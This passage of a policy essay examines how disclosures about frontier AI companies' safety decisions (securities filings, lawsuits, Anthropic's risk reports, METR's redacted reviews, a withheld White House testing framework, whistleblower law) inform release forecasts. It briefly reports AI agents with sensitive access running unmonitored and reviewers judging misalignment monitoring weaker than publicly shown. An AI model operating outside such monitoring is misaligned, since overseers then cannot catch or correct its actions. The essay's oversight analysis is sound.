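No securities rule specifically requires a company to announce a failed safety test or a paused training run. It may have to disclose such news if it would matter to investors, but its own lawyers first judge whether it would. Companies can also black out contract terms they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. Lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in securities filings, so a warning is informative mainly when its wording changes, as it did before Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. Alphabet and Meta file the same reports, but they are so large that a decision about one model may never appear in them. OpenAI was still private in late November.

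Courts can obtain information that no disclosure law covers, because witnesses have to answer under oath. Musk's lawsuit produced Kolter's account of the delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested and Sutskever's description of the memo about Altman. But this evidence usually arrives late, and Sutskever testified almost two years after Altman's dismissal. Lawyers also ask only about what might help their case, and judges often let companies keep documents sealed. Trials are about conflicts, so a forecaster who relied on them would probably overestimate how often boards and chief executives clash.

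### Voluntary reports and surveys

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes well beyond what the law requires. It has sections on the company's review before internal deployment and on changes to who reviews the reports. It also discloses that by 15 July Anthropic had an unreleased model, called only "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Knowing that such a model exists is one of the things that would most improve a forecast of the next release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several embarrassing admissions by the company, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

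*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the report with the private version Anthropic gave METR. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Both versions point to a figure below 2, but only the private one showed how close the company thought it might be. A forecaster who had seen the private version would have been less surprised by the declaration in November.

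Surveys are weaker evidence. For its February report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about their use of its models. METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. The Future of Life Institute sends companies a questionnaire for its safety index, but they can decline to answer, and the institute has no inside access to check the answers it gets.

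### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR published two reviews of the August report under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but examples missing from the public report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

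METR had much better access for its November work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

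This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its main assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so forecasters can see roughly where the gaps are.

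A report without redactions can still leave out evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised.

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive it. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members. They have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. By early December the arrangement had lasted less than two months, which is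 too short to show whether the access will be permanent.

Even an unredacted METR report might not show who can stop a release, because METR was studying risk and the pace of research, not the chain of command. METR also depends on companies agreeing to take part. Its list of publications, *Updates*, includes repeated reviews of Anthropic and several of OpenAI, but none devoted to Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Google and Meta joined a broader study of AI agents, which Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* describes. METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence it could publish.

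### The government's unpublished testing framework

Forecasts of release dates also depend on a US government document that outsiders cannot read. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

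The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but the administration still declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld on 30 October. The 30 records run to 60 pages and include the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations.

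Those seven pages could matter more for a release forecast than a company's safety framework. A forecaster needs to know which models the government reviews, how long a review takes and what happens if officials object. If a company plans to release a model in three weeks but the rules call for a 30-day review that has not begun, the forecaster should expect a delay. The company may still release on schedule if the rules don't cover the model.

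### Employees who want to speak out

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain common, and breaking one can still lead to dismissal or a lawsuit.

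SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a danger or a breach of the law, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A reported danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects employees who go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company, but not those who go to a newspaper. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

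European law goes further. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on a report, or if the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, companies may not stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays some informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. An Anthropic employee who believes the company misled investors about a safety test could report it to the Commission.

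None of these rules covers an engineer whose only information is that the next model will be a month late. Whistleblower laws are therefore unlikely to give forecasters much evidence about routine decisions, although a report to officials may eventually lead to a public investigation.

### The case against disclosing more

Companies mainly object that disclosure helps their rivals. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If so, publishing it might speed up the progress that worries METR, and companies that learn they are close to their rivals might also cut their safety work. This is a strong argument for hiding training methods, but a much weaker one for hiding who can veto a release, since a rival would gain very little from knowing that.

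Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that rivals should learn some of each other's secrets. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to exchange details of their safety methods in private, so they learn from each other mainly through publication. Published evidence also lets outside scientists judge whether an evaluator did a good job, while publishing only the verdict makes it easier for a company to hire a friendly evaluator. Cotra works at METR, so has an interest in how people judge evaluators, but the proposal would expose METR's own work to criticism. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

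Security justifies some kinds of secrecy better than others. A description of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and a report of an unfixed flaw could help an attacker. The number of times safety staff objected to a release would help neither. Companies can publish flaws after fixing them.

Legal exposure may be the hardest objection to answer. If an engineer writes "I think this model is unsafe" and the company releases it anyway, anyone who later sues will want to use that sentence as evidence. Company lawyers might advise staff to raise doubts only in conversation. Aviation offers a partial solution. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, but the law bars people from using them as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Similar protection for published summaries would remove some of companies' fear of lawsuits. Extending it to the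 underlying records would go too far, because injured people could lose the evidence they need.

Companies may also write their records with outsiders in mind, as central bankers apparently did once they knew their transcripts would become public. The two versions of Anthropic's risk report suggest this already happens. An outside reviewer who reads both versions can report the difference, as METR did, but only if the company allows it.

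Companies sometimes support disclosure laws. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53 and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, as opponents. A company that already publishes a safety framework has less to lose from a law that requires its rivals to publish one too.

### Publishing now, publishing later or telling only a regulator

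Immediate publication helps forecasters most, but it also creates the greatest risk of helping rivals and discouraging frank writing. Delay reduces both risks but makes the information less useful. In the earlier example, finding out whether a safety head had a veto was worth 0.04 in expected Brier score. If the company publishes the answer a year late, and there is a 15% chance that the answer has changed by then, a forecaster who reads that there was a veto should move from 30% to 44% instead of 50%, and one who reads that there was none should move to 16% instead of 10%. The value falls by about half, to 0.02. For a fact about a single release, such as a test result, a year's delay would destroy nearly all of the value for forecasting that release, though the result would still add to the record.

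A company can disclose far more to a regulator or an auditor than to the public. The UK Parliament's business committee is testing how much more. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give the committee METR's unredacted report because the redacted information was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity could justify not publishing the report, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. Byrne asked for a copy by 11 December.

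Byrne's argument is sound. A confidential copy would let someone outside the company and METR check the work, but it would not directly help anyone forecasting from public information. Governments may also lose access they had come to expect. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

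Confidential disclosure can still help forecasters if the regulator acts in public. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has broken its safety framework. Suppose also that a regulator that receives confidential reports would open a public investigation in 60% of cases where the company had broken its framework and in 5% of cases where it had complied. Seeing an investigation would then raise a forecaster's estimate of the probability of a breach from 10% to 57%, and seeing none would lower it to 4.5%. To make that calculation, forecasters need to know roughly what the regulator sees and when it acts. They could attempt it for California, whose law is public, but not for the White House framework while its rules remain secret.

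The best form of disclosure depends on the information. Companies could immediately publish the names of the people who can stop a release. A few weeks after each decision, they could publish the number of internal objections without naming the objectors. They should give details of their security and training methods to a regulator or an auditor, who could publish whether each company had followed its own rules.
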